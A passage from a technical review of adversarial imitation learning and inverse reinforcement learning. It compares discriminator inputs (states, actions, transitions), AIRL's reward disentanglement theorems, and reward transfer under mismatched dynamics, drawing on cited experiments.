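Orsini and colleagues used datasets of 11 demonstrations, keeping only every 20th step. The discriminator received single states, state-action pairs, transitions, or transitions with the action. They also randomly varied dozens of other settings, including the reinforcement learning algorithm and the learning rates. For each type of input, they report the 95th percentile of the scores, which is about what an engineer could expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

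Actions helped on most of the tasks with machine-generated demonstrations, but discriminators that didn't see them did almost as well. Because so many other settings varied, this result is unlikely to depend on one lucky configuration. But it comes from well-tuned systems, and the tuning used the true reward, which an engineer who needs imitation learning often doesn't have. The scores are also averaged over all of training, so inputs that make learning fast score higher.

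A smaller comparison points the same way but with one large exception. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced AIRL, whose discriminator has the form

D(s,a,s') = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)), with f = g + γh(s') − h(s)

Here g is the learned reward, which can depend on the state and action, g(s,a), or on the state alone, g(s). The term h is a learned function of the state. The experiments tested both versions of the reward on four tasks with unchanged dynamics, using 50 demonstrations and averaging over five runs.

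| Task | GAIL | AIRL with g(s,a) | AIRL with g(s) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | 1,811.2 |

The state-only reward scored lower on all four tasks. The difference was small on Swimmer and Pendulum and moderate on Ant, but on HalfCheetah the score fell by more than half.

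However, this experiment measures how much performance drops when the reward depends only on the state, a restriction Fu and colleagues imposed so that the reward would still work under different dynamics. It does not test a state-only discriminator. Even in the g(s) column, the discriminator uses the action, because its formula contains π(a|s).

The ranking may also change with the reinforcement learning algorithm. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) replaced TRPO with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience, and trained it together with AIRL's discriminator. In that system, the state-only reward gave the best imitation.

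### Human demonstrations

When Orsini and colleagues used human demonstrations, their result reversed. Leaving out the actions gave better scores on the door and hammer tasks, and they single out door opening as a task where ignoring the expert's actions is better.

Orsini and colleagues suspect a timing problem. The human operators decided when they had finished, and some took more than 200 steps, while the learner's runs always lasted exactly 200. The learner therefore had to make similar movements at a different speed. A more general possible explanation is that human behaviour is erratic. People pause to think, for example, so the same posture can come with either no movement or a decisive one.

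Suppose a human moves a hand 60 centimetres to a door handle in 300 steps, at 0.2 centimetres per step. A learner with 200 steps has to move 0.3 centimetres per step. If the actions are speed commands, all of the learner's actions differ from the human's, so D(s,a) can separate the two perfectly even though the hand follows the same path. D(s,s') can do the same from the distance between consecutive positions. A discriminator that sees only single positions cannot, because both sets of positions are spread along the path in the same way. This advantage disappears if the state includes the hand's speed.

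If this explanation is right, actions from a human who worked to the learner's time limit might be useful, because noise in human actions is not the problem. The evidence comes from only two tasks, and Orsini and colleagues caution against drawing general conclusions from it. They also suspect that some of the hammer demonstrations were failures, which raises the separate problem of suboptimal experts.

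### When control style gives the learner away

A discriminator that can identify the learner with near certainty gives the learner little guidance. With GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), two actions with D = 0.5 and D = 0.4 earn 0.69 and 0.51. If an obvious clue lowers D to 0.002 and 0.001, the rewards fall to about the same values, and the learner can hardly tell which action is better. Motor commands could provide such a clue, since two controllers can produce similar motion with different commands.

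The Klask robot seems to be a good example of when to leave the expert's actions out. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second in each direction, while the GAIL learner could go up to 1.0 and commanded exactly that speed on 99.65% of steps. The learner played poorly, drifting passively towards the centre. Sohm and colleagues note that the discriminator may have told the expert from the learner by the size of their commands alone.

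This is doubtful because the discriminator was right only 55–60% of the time, whereas a rule that attributed every command above 0.2 to the learner would have been right almost all the time. Sohm and colleagues froze the discriminator whenever it became too accurate on the learner's data, which may have kept it from using the clue fully. They didn't run a version without actions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether removing them would have helped.

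A difference is also less clearly irrelevant when the learner can remove it. The Klask learner could have matched the expert by giving gentler commands, and a working discriminator would have pushed it to do so. Limiting its commands to the expert's range would have removed the clue while keeping the actions.

Zhu and Wang (2026) tried both inputs in *TAD*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter robot policy, which started with a success rate of 26.2%, to put objects on a plate in simulation. The discriminator compared the policy's behaviour with a fixed set of recordings from a stronger policy. The state input was eight joint positions.

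| Discriminator input | Policy's learning rate | Discriminator accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions | At most 0.00001 | 0.998 | 25.4% |
| States and actions, weaker discriminator training | At most 0.00001 | 0.7–0.8 | about 26% |
| States only | 0.000002 | about 0.78 | 26.2% |
| States only | 0.00005 | not reported | 68.8% |

In the first row, the discriminator is nearly perfect and the policy doesn't improve, which looks like the predicted failure. But neither weakening the discriminator nor removing the actions helped. The policy improved at a higher learning rate, and further training with more updates per batch raised success to 76.6%. Zhu and Wang never tried state-action input at the higher rate, and they point out that the runs differ in several settings.

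Another of their experiments supports the learning rate as the explanation. The stronger policy scored each of the learner's own actions during training, which gives much more direct information about actions than recordings do. This method also got stuck at the low learning rate, at 28.1%, but at the higher one it reached 81.6% with a fifth as many practice runs as the best adversarial result. So information about actions was valuable here, in a form that the discriminator didn't have.

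### When the learner has different moves

The case for dropping actions is much stronger when the learner cannot perform the expert's actions at all. A human hand and a robot gripper have different controls. Even with two robots, the same number may be, for example, a target angle on one and a torque on the other, so a discriminator that compares these numbers is comparing unrelated quantities.

Transitions leave out the action's numbers but can still reveal the action. In *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space*, Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this with agents that cross a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps. Some agents move one square at a time, either in four directions or in eight like a chess king. Others always jump, either like a chess knight or to any square on the edge of the surrounding five-by-five block.

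Suppose the expert moves one square at a time and the learner jumps like a knight. D(s,s') can reach 1 on all the expert's data and 0 on all the learner's based only on whether s and s' are neighbouring squares. A jump towards the goal then earns no more reward than a jump into a trap. Unlike the Klask learner, this learner cannot remove the difference by changing its policy.

Żołna and colleagues tested all 16 pairings of expert and learner on two kinds of map, with five runs each. They compared several inputs:

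- Consecutive states, as in GAIfO.
- Single states, which contain no move at all.
- Pairs of states separated by a random gap, with a minimum gap of three in the experiments. Two squares that are six columns and one row apart could come from three knight's jumps or from seven single steps, so the pair says something about the direction of travel without exposing the individual moves.
- All pairs that contain a given state, with the discriminator's scores averaged. The lowest scores, where it is most confident that the pair is the learner's, rise to the average first. This reduces the influence of pairs that mainly reveal how the learner moves.

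In the eight pairings with no moves in common, learners trained on consecutive states never succeeded more than 5% of the time. Learners trained on single states or averaged pairs did very well there, provided they also did some runs without the imitation reward. Random gaps gave results similar to those from averaged pairs. When the expert and the learner had the same moves, consecutive states worked about as well as averaged pairs, so the missing action labels did not cause the low success rates.

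On fully visible maps, single states did worse than pairs, apparently because the discriminator memorised the expert's maps. The gap nearly closed with unlimited expert data. With 1,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000, neither single nor consecutive states ever got above 50% success, while each of the other two inputs did so in eight of the 16 pairings.

These learners also received a task reward of +1 or −1 at the end of each run. Without it, every method did worse and the differences between inputs shrank. In a three-dimensional navigation game where the agents' controls overlapped, the choice of input made no clear difference once the learner had runs without imitation. Żołna and colleagues give a convincing reason to avoid consecutive states when the agents share no moves, but they don't establish a general ranking of the inputs.

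Changing the input is not enough if the learner cannot reproduce the expert's motion. In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated point demonstrations along nearly the same path, half of them too fast for it to match. Exceeding its speed limit ended the run. GAIfO reached the goal in 15% of trials. When the demonstrations covered five different paths, two of them feasible, it succeeded in 50%.

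Dropping the actions made the demonstrations usable, but the learner still needed a way to decide which to follow. The method therefore keeps the transition discriminator but gives less weight to expert transitions unlike any the learner has experienced. It judges how unfamiliar a transition is by training a network to reconstruct the learner's own transitions and measuring its error on the expert's. As the learner gains experience, more of the demonstrations can count. Success rose to 90% in one setting and 100% in the other, over 20 training runs in each.

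### When only some actions are available

A dataset may have action labels for only part of each demonstration. AGAIL, the method in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (Sun and Ma, 2019), trains a state-only discriminator, D(s), on every recorded state and adds a second reward wherever a label exists. For each labelled state, AGAIL samples an action from the learner's policy. A network called the guide then estimates how probable the expert's action is, given the state and the sampled action, and the learner receives a higher reward when that probability is high.

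They hid different shares of the labels at random and averaged over six runs.

| Task | GAIL, all labels | D(s), no labels | AGAIL, 25% of labels | AGAIL, 50% | AGAIL, 75% | AGAIL, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 188.6 | 188.3 | 197.9 | 193.6 | 197.2 | 18.4 |
| Hopper | 2,500 | 2,600 | 2,700 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 2,300 | 2,000 | 2,200 | 2,300 | 2,600 | 2,300 |
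| Humanoid | 509 | 545 | 542 | 549 | 571 | 586 |

GAIL and D(s) are close on all four tasks, which agrees with Orsini and colleagues. A quarter of the labels gave results at least about as good as D(s) everywhere. More labels helped slightly on the humanoid but hurt badly on the hopper, and on CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole, the full set was disastrous. (The humanoid results say little, because the policy that supplied the demonstrations scored only about 524, compared with 9,575 for the expert in the 2016 GAIL experiments.)

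Sun and Ma suggest that the demonstrated actions were poor because they came from a single snapshot of an unstable training run. That doesn't fit well with the first column, where GAIL did fine with all of the same labels. The guide is a more likely cause. Sun and Ma set its weight equal to the share of labels available, so runs with more labels also had a stronger guide reward. The guide also doesn't require the learner's action to match the expert's. CartPole has only two actions, so the guide could predict the expert's action perfectly even if the learner always chose the opposite one. The experiment shows that a few labels can help, but it can't show that additional labels are harmful in themselves.

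### Choosing an input

D(s,a) is the sensible default when the learner has the expert's body and controls and the recorded actions are reliable. It is also the only one of the three inputs that allows a higher reward for the action that uses less energy when two actions lead to the same state. On the machine-generated demonstrations that researchers mostly use, omitting the actions usually reduces performance only slightly, but restricting the discriminator to states can occasionally reduce it a lot, as on HalfCheetah.

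| Situation | Input to try first |
|---|---|
| Same controls, reliable actions | State-action pairs |
| Same controls, no recorded actions | Transitions |
| Same controls, a few recorded actions | States, with an extra reward where labels exist |
| Same path, but a different speed | Single states without speeds |
| No moves in common | Single states if demonstrations are plentiful, otherwise distant pairs of states |
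| Some of the expert's motion is impossible for the learner | Transitions, with less weight on the impossible ones |

The evidence for these rows is uneven. A clear mechanism and a controlled experiment support the finding that consecutive states fail when moves are disjoint. The advice about speed rests on two human datasets and a suspected cause, and none of these studies isolated the effect of control style. An engineer who has recorded actions and a way to judge the result should therefore try training with and without the actions, tuning the learning rate separately for each.

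## Does a reward that ignores actions survive a change of dynamics?

If an engineer lengthens the simulated humanoid's legs, the old policy no longer works well, and GAIL leaves no reward for training a new one. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to supply such a reward. They argue that it should depend only on states, because a reward that depends on actions can contain assumptions about what those actions do that may be false for the new body. This reason applies even when the action data are complete and reliable.

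### Reward shaping

Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward at every step, where Φ(s) is any function of the state, called a potential, does not change which policy is best. Over a whole run, the extra terms cancel from one step to the next and leave only −Φ(s₀), so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999.

Shaping can speed up learning, for example by giving a robot points for getting closer to its goal. It is a problem for IRL because the expert behaves the same way under the original and shaped rewards. Kang restates an older result from econometrics that, for an expert who likes to randomise, two rewards r(s,a) produce the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping, with Φ(s') replaced by its expected value.

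Fu and colleagues show how shaping can do harm with an example that has three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. From A or B, the only move is back to S. The true reward is 1 for each visit to A and −1 for each visit to B. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B, shaping moves the payment one step earlier:

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
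|---|---|---|
| Action a in S | 0 | 0.9 |
| Action b in S | 0 | −0.9 |
| Leaving A | 1 | 0 |
| Leaving B | −1 | 0 |

A learner that starts in S and always chooses a gets a return of 4.74 under either reward. If the two actions are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, the shaped reward still gives 0.9 for a. A learner trained on it goes to B every time, and its return is 4.74 under the shaped reward but −4.74 under the true reward.

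Shaping causes harm here because the reward stores it as a function of the state and action. If the reward computed γΦ(s') − Φ(s) from the state s' that the learner actually reached, the shaping terms would still cancel after the dynamics changed. But r(s,a) does not depend on s', so it can only include the value of Φ at the state the action led to under the old dynamics.

### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

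Before AIRL, Finn and colleagues put the learner's policy into the discriminator so that training would produce a usable cost. Their discriminator classifies whole trajectories, and Fu and colleagues found that the method learned poorly on all but the simplest of their standard tasks. AIRL applies the same idea to single transitions, with D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)). The policy's reward is log D − log(1−D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s), so the learner maximises f plus an entropy bonus.

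Suppose training succeeds, so that the learner's policy equals the expert's and D is ½ everywhere. Then exp f must equal π_E(a|s), so f = log π_E(a|s). For an expert who maximises return plus entropy, this is the advantage of the action, meaning its value minus the overall value of the state. The advantage is a valid reward in the original environment, but it rewards the learner for doing what the expert did there. So if f can be any function of s and a, AIRL learns something much like the shaped reward in the three-state example.

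To avoid this, AIRL sets f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s). The last two terms have the form of shaping, so h can absorb the shaping and leave g free of it. In a deterministic environment with a true reward r(s), the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), where V is the expert's value function. The two formulas match if g = r and h = V, or more generally if g = r + (1−γ)c and h = V + c for any constant c. Kang proves that these are the only solutions under the conditions discussed below. After training, the engineer can discard h and the discriminator and train a new policy on g.

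### A reward without actions still needs the expert's actions

AIRL cannot learn from motion capture or video without action labels, because its discriminator uses the expert's actions even when its reward is g(s). GAIfO needs no action labels, but its reward, like GAIL's, becomes constant once the learner matches the expert. Removing the actions from a GAIL discriminator therefore does not make its reward transferable. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes f-IRL, which aims to learn a transferable reward without action labels. It adjusts a stationary reward function until a policy trained on it visits each state as often as the expert does.

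### The two theorems

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled from the dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics in a given set. Their first theorem gives three conditions for learning such a reward in a single environment: the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics satisfy a condition called decomposability, and IRL finds a state-only reward that explains the expert's policy. The learned reward then equals the true one plus a constant, so it is disentangled for all dynamics.

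The proof works by looking for shaping that a state-only reward could hide. In a deterministic environment, the learned reward would have to be

r'(s) = r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. All the states the learner can reach from s in one step must therefore have the same potential. Call two states linked if some state leads to both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Decomposability means that every state is linked to every other, so the potential is the same everywhere and shaping only adds a constant to the reward.

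The three-state example fails this condition. S leads to both A and B, so those two are linked, but no state leads to both S and A. A state-only reward can therefore still contain some shaping. With a potential of 0 at S and 2 at both A and B, the shaped reward is 1.8 in S, −1 in A and −3 in B. It gives every policy the same return as the true reward, even after a and b are swapped. But if a new environment lets the learner stay where it is, the two rewards lead to different policies. The best policy under the true reward is to go to A and stay there, for a return of 9. The best policy under the learned reward is to stay in S, for an apparent return of 18 and a true return of 0.

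Demonstrations from an environment where the learner could already stay in S would have prevented this mistake. S would then lead to all three states, which would link them, and the expert's choice not to stay in S would contradict the shaped reward. Fu and colleagues suggest adding a waiting move at every state as one way to satisfy the condition. Kang warns that deterministic environments with few choices at each state routinely fail it.

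The second theorem is a converse: if the true reward is state-only, a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only too. "All dynamics" includes those in which actions have no effect, where every action is equally good under the true reward. A learned reward r'(s,a) that was higher for one action than the others would make only that action optimal, so the two rewards would not have the same optimal policies.

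Fu and colleagues state this theorem too broadly, for rewards that may also depend on the next state. The reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), computed from the state actually reached, depends on s' and still has the right optimal policy under any dynamics. The theorem is correct for rewards that depend only on the state and action.

### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and four actions, where only one state gave a reward. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but learned a shaped version of it when g also depended on the action.

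These problems had random transitions, so the result goes beyond the deterministic case. The randomness probably helped, because a potential stays hidden only if its expected next value is the same under all four actions in every state. That gives 48 equations in 16 unknowns, and with randomly drawn probabilities, only a constant potential is likely to satisfy them all.

The other two experiments changed the dynamics of continuous tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. It could go round a wall on the left during training but had to go round on the right in the test. In the other, a four-legged simulated "ant" learned to run forwards, and its two front legs were shrunken and disabled for the test. Each IRL method learned a reward in the original environment and then used it to train a new policy in the changed one.

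| Method | Changed maze | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL with g(s) | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL with g(s,a) | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Trajectory discriminator, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Trajectory discriminator, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, not retrained | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

(Means of five runs. Higher is better.)

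In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The state-action reward encouraged the point to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the ant learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling with its hind legs. None of the other imitation methods got it to move forwards. Still, training on the state-only reward achieved only about 41% of the score from training on the true reward.

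The comparison with GAIL is not a fair test, because the GAIL policy was not retrained with the new body. AIRL with g(s,a) is a better control, since Fu and colleagues retrained it in the same way as the state-only version and it failed on both tasks. The trajectory discriminator failed with either type of reward, so removing the actions is not enough if the method learns poorly in the first place.

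The reward term in AIRL was also a linear function of its inputs, while h was a small neural network. A linear reward leaves little room for shaping and extrapolates linearly to postures the expert never showed, such as crawling. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence for large reward networks than for simple reward functions.

### What exact recovery requires

First, a reward g(s) restricts the task. Like a transition discriminator, it cannot favor the less tiring of two actions that lead to the same state. On the original body, this limitation could be less visible because AIRL also learns a policy that copies the expert's choices. A new learner trained on g would get no reward for saving energy.

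When the environment is random, AIRL's f may never exactly match the expert's advantage, because f contains h(s'), the value of the state that happened to come next, whereas the advantage contains an average over possible next states. Kang notes that a later variant of AIRL fixes this by replacing h(s') with its expected value under a learned model of the dynamics.

The variant does not fix the second problem, which is that averaging over next states can hide shaping. Suppose one action always leads to a state with potential 1, while another leads to states with potentials 0 and 2 equally often. Both actions have an expected potential of 1, so the expert's choices between them don't reveal that the potentials differ. Recovering the reward in a random environment requires actions varied enough that only a constant potential has equal averages everywhere. The four actions in the random 16-state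 problems probably met this requirement, but AIRL cannot enforce it.

Kang's proof also assumes that training reaches the exact saddle point and that the data cover every state. Neither holds for a neural network trained on a few recordings. Fu and colleagues also found that the discriminator tends to "forget" the reward signal it gave earlier policies, so the final reward may help refine a nearly expert policy but be useless for training one from scratch. To reduce the problem, they kept samples from the previous 20 iterations among the discriminator's negative examples.

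Even recovering the reward up to a constant can be a problem if runs can end early, because the constant is harmless only if all runs last equally long. Suppose the true reward is one point for each upright tick, and a fall ends the run. If the learned reward is two points lower everywhere, each upright tick scores minus one, and the humanoid does best by falling at once.

Even when a reward transfers to new dynamics, the learner still has to train a new policy on it, which takes a simulator or real environment with those dynamics and enough practice to relearn the task. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) tested this retraining step on ship routes in the Arctic, with new destinations instead of new dynamics. Policies trained from scratch on AIRL's frozen state-only reward reached their destinations in about 81% of episodes, compared with 8.9% for random movement. With a variant of AIRL that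 also infers a hidden context, a new policy trained on the reward succeeded about 59% of the time, while the policy trained alongside the reward succeeded only 4% of the time, so a reward can be useful even when the policy trained with it performs poorly.

### Disputes about the proof

Later researchers often found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, and some blamed the decomposability condition. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing it with a condition on P, the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy. They require P − I, where I is the identity matrix, to have rank |S| − 1, meaning that all but one of its rows are linearly independent.

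Zhang and colleagues support this with an example that has three states. An agent can never leave the first or third state, and from the middle one it moves to each of the three with probability ⅓. Decomposability holds because the middle state links all three, but the rank is only 1, and they conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward.

Whether they are right depends on how actions affect the next state, which P leaves out. If every action in the middle state gives the same probabilities for the next state, the expert's choices contain no information about the reward. This is a counterexample to the first theorem as Fu and colleagues wrote it, because their definition also counts links created by chance. But if three different actions lead to the three states and the expert picks them equally often, P is the same, and the reward is recoverable up to a constant by the earlier argument about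 potentials.

The new condition can also hold when recovery is impossible. Suppose two buttons both move a token one square clockwise round a ring of four squares. P − I has rank three, as required, but the expert's choice of button contains no information about which squares it prefers. If the second button moved the token anticlockwise in a new environment, the learner would not know which button to press. The proof averages over the expert's actions, which discards the comparisons between actions that IRL learns from. It also relies on a discount factor approaching 1, since γP − I has full rank for any γ below 1.

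Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments with randomly drawn transition probabilities. They infer that AIRL itself does not cause failed transfers, but this doesn't follow if the rank condition is insufficient for transfer. Real bodies also move only to nearby states, whereas in the basic random model any state can lead to any other.

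Both papers found that the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL affects how well the learned reward transfers, which is more useful than their theory. They compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's experience, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience. The tests covered three pairs of mazes, the ant with disabled legs and an ant with legs twice as long, with five random seeds each. Rewards learned with PPO transferred well. When SAC then trained the new policy on those rewards, the results came close to training on the true reward in all five cases. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, although SAC imitated better in the original environment.

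The cause is unclear. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to SAC's entropy bonus, which can leave traces of the old policy in the reward. But its proof assumes that the learner is rewarded for randomness and the expert isn't, whereas AIRL's derivation assumes that both are. The other paper attributes it to the extra noise from reusing old data. In either case, an engineer who wants a reusable reward should not choose the training algorithm by how well its policy imitates the expert.

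### Demonstrations from several environments

Watching the expert under different dynamics can also expose shaping. In the three-state example, an expert who chooses a before the swap and b after it isn't being rewarded for choosing a. This approach can work even when the true reward depends on actions.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough for the recovered reward to transfer to any other dynamics. With one expert, the guarantee covers only small changes to the dynamics. If the humanoid's demonstrations came from one body, the reward might still transfer to a body with slightly longer legs, but the guarantee would not cover a body with a missing leg.

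Demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, so it matters which environments they come from. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) first collects demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, then chooses the dynamics that most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. The rate in its guarantee doesn't depend on how many sets of dynamics are available, and in experiments the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

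If the engineer already knows the target environment, the method can take it into account while learning the reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses such an approach. It also points out that the reward to transfer is defined only after someone chooses a normalisation, a rule for picking one reward from the many that explain the expert.

Goals may change together with the dynamics, and *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) describes transfer to new combinations of the two as unreliable. Its method learns separate representations of the dynamics and the goal so that it can recombine them. In simulation, it transferred better than earlier methods, but it used limited supervision from the target task.

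### When the assumed dynamics are slightly wrong

These results all assume that the IRL algorithm uses the dynamics in which the expert acted. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by shaping, positive scaling, or redistribution over next states. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's different outcomes but keeps the action's expected reward the same under those dynamics.

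Suppose the humanoid falls on 10% of its steps. A reward term of −100 for staying upright and +900 for falling then averages zero, so adding it doesn't change the expected reward. If falls actually happen on 11% of steps, the same term adds an average of 10 per step. Under the assumed 10%, the term looks harmless, but training on the resulting reward could teach the humanoid to take steps that risk a fall. Scaling up the term can make the error arbitrarily large, even when the assumed dynamics are only slightly wrong.

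*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) turns this into a general theorem. To measure the distance between two rewards, it removes shaping and redistribution, rescales each reward to length one, and takes half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites. If the assumed dynamics differ from the true ones at all, no algorithm based on the standard models of expert behaviour can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards.

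The same holds for the discount factor. Shaping with a potential of 1,000 is harmless if the algorithm uses the right γ, but if it assumes 0.99 and the expert uses 0.98, an unwanted 10 points per step remain. Small errors in the observed policy can also correspond to large errors in the reward, which is a concern whenever the algorithm estimates the policy from a few demonstrations. By contrast, a wrong assumption about how much the expert values randomness doesn't change how the learned reward ranks policies.

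These worst-case results prove that a badly wrong reward can fit the data, but an algorithm biased toward small or simple rewards would be unlikely to assign 900 points to a fall. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the reward, but better models reduced those errors.

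A state-only reward may provide some protection, because it must give the same state the same reward whichever action the learner takes. If a more careful step leads to a fall only 5% of the time, rewards of +900 for a fall and −100 otherwise average −50 for that step, not zero. Those rewards would then contradict the expert's preference for careful steps. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the allowed rewards could avoid some of their negative results if the allowed set includes the true reward, but they leave open how far this helps.

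AIRL does not need a formula for the dynamics, because its learner trains in an environment. But if the expert walked on a real floor and the learner trains in a simulator with slightly different friction, using that simulator amounts to assuming the wrong dynamics.

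## What if the learner trains in a different world from the expert's?

A simulator with the wrong friction can harm the policy as well as the reward. For example, engineers might record a humanoid walking on a real floor, train a learner in a simulator, and load the policy onto a robot that walks on a wet floor. The demonstrations, the training and the deployment then take place in three different environments, but GAIL's guarantees assume that all three have the same dynamics.

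### Which environments have to match

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*, sort imitation methods by the environments they assume to be equal. These are some of the methods they compare:

| Method | Demonstrations | Training dynamics | Deployment dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | States and actions | Same as the expert's | Same as the expert's |
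| GAIfO, IDDM | States | Same as the expert's | Same as the expert's |
| AIRL | States and actions | Same as the expert's | Different |
| I2L | States | Different from the expert's | Same as in training |
| GARAT | States | Different from the expert's | Same as the expert's |
| HIDIL | States and actions | Different from the expert's | Same as the expert's |
| Robust-GAILfO | States | Different from the expert's | Same as the expert's, or different from both |

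AIRL has to retrain the policy in the new environment. GARAT uses trial runs in the real environment to correct the simulator, and HIDIL uses the expert's recorded actions to learn how the real environment responds to actions. I2L trains in the environment where its policy will run, but Robust-GAILfO does not.

The rows describe different problems, so a method that solves one may not help with another. I2L suits a car that learns from recordings of a different car, because it will drive with the same gears it trained with. Robust-GAILfO suits a robot that trains in an inaccurate simulator and then has to work in the expert's environment.

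### Impossible transitions

When the dynamics change, the expert's actions no longer have the same effects, so a discriminator that sees actions rewards the learner for the wrong ones. Removing actions from the discriminator's input only partly solves the problem, because the expert's state transitions also depend on the dynamics.

Suppose the expert hops on Earth and the learner trains at half gravity. At 50 steps a second, a body in the air gains about 0.2 metres per second of downward speed per step on Earth, but 0.1 at half gravity. Moving the joints in mid-air can't change how fast the centre of mass falls. D(s,s') can therefore identify the learner whenever it leaves the ground, however well it hops. Real robots that imitate human recordings have the same problem. *ZEST* (2026) notes that many acrobatic motions become infeasible under a robot's real limits on torque and speed.

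*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2022) gives a simpler example, in which the expert crosses a grid diagonally but the learner can move only horizontally and vertically. As with the learner that jumped like a chess knight, the best D(s,s') gives every move a reward of zero.

A discriminator that sees single states still gives some guidance here. Suppose the expert moves along a diagonal of five squares, and the learner follows it in a staircase that visits those five and four others. If each run weights its squares equally, the best D(s) is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.111) ≈ 0.64 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the learner gets a reward of about 1.03 for each visit to a diagonal square and nothing for visiting any other.

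*State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Gangwani and Peng, 2020) measures how much a change in gravity hurts imitation in simulated bodies. The learner received one demonstration of 1,000 states, recorded at normal gravity, and trained at either normal or half gravity. The table includes I2L, the method the paper introduces.

| Task | GAIfO, normal gravity | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, normal gravity | I2L, half gravity |
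|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,082 | 1,518 | 5,240 | 4,155 |
| Walker2d | 3,122 | 2,995 | 4,107 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 2,121 | 1,683 | 2,751 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 | 594 | 3,320 | 1,617 |

When gravity changed, GAIfO lost 70% of its score on HalfCheetah and 83% on Ant, but only 4% on Walker2d, so the effect of the same change can depend heavily on the body. Using a discriminator that sees only single states, D(s), did not reliably prevent large losses either. When the learner's body was twice as dense, GAIL with D(s) fell from 5,974 to 923 on HalfCheetah. Part of each drop may occur because the task is harder in the new world, so comparing methods within one world is more informative than comparing scores across worlds.

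### Copying the expert's accidents

A mismatch can do harm even when the learner can match the expert perfectly. In the earlier example, the humanoid is either upright or fallen, and γ = 0.9. Suppose now that it can't get up after a fall. The expert walks on ice. It always chooses to step, but it slips and falls on one step in ten, so it spends 5.26 discounted ticks upright. The learner trains on a dry floor, where stepping would keep it upright for all 10. To match the expert's states, it has to fall on purpose by lunging one time in ten.

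If the worlds are swapped, with the expert on the dry floor and the learner on ice, no policy can match the expert. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) test for a matching policy by checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution. But the test doesn't require the solution to be valid probabilities. On ice, the equations have a solution in which the learner steps with probability 1.11 and lunges with probability −0.11.

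The same paper bounds how much a mismatch can cost. Let d be the largest difference between the two worlds' dynamics for any state and action, adding up the absolute differences in the probabilities of all next states. Compare a learner that matches an expert from the other world with one that matches an expert from its own. If the reward depends only on the state and lies between −1 and 1, their returns differ by at most

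γd/(1−γ)²

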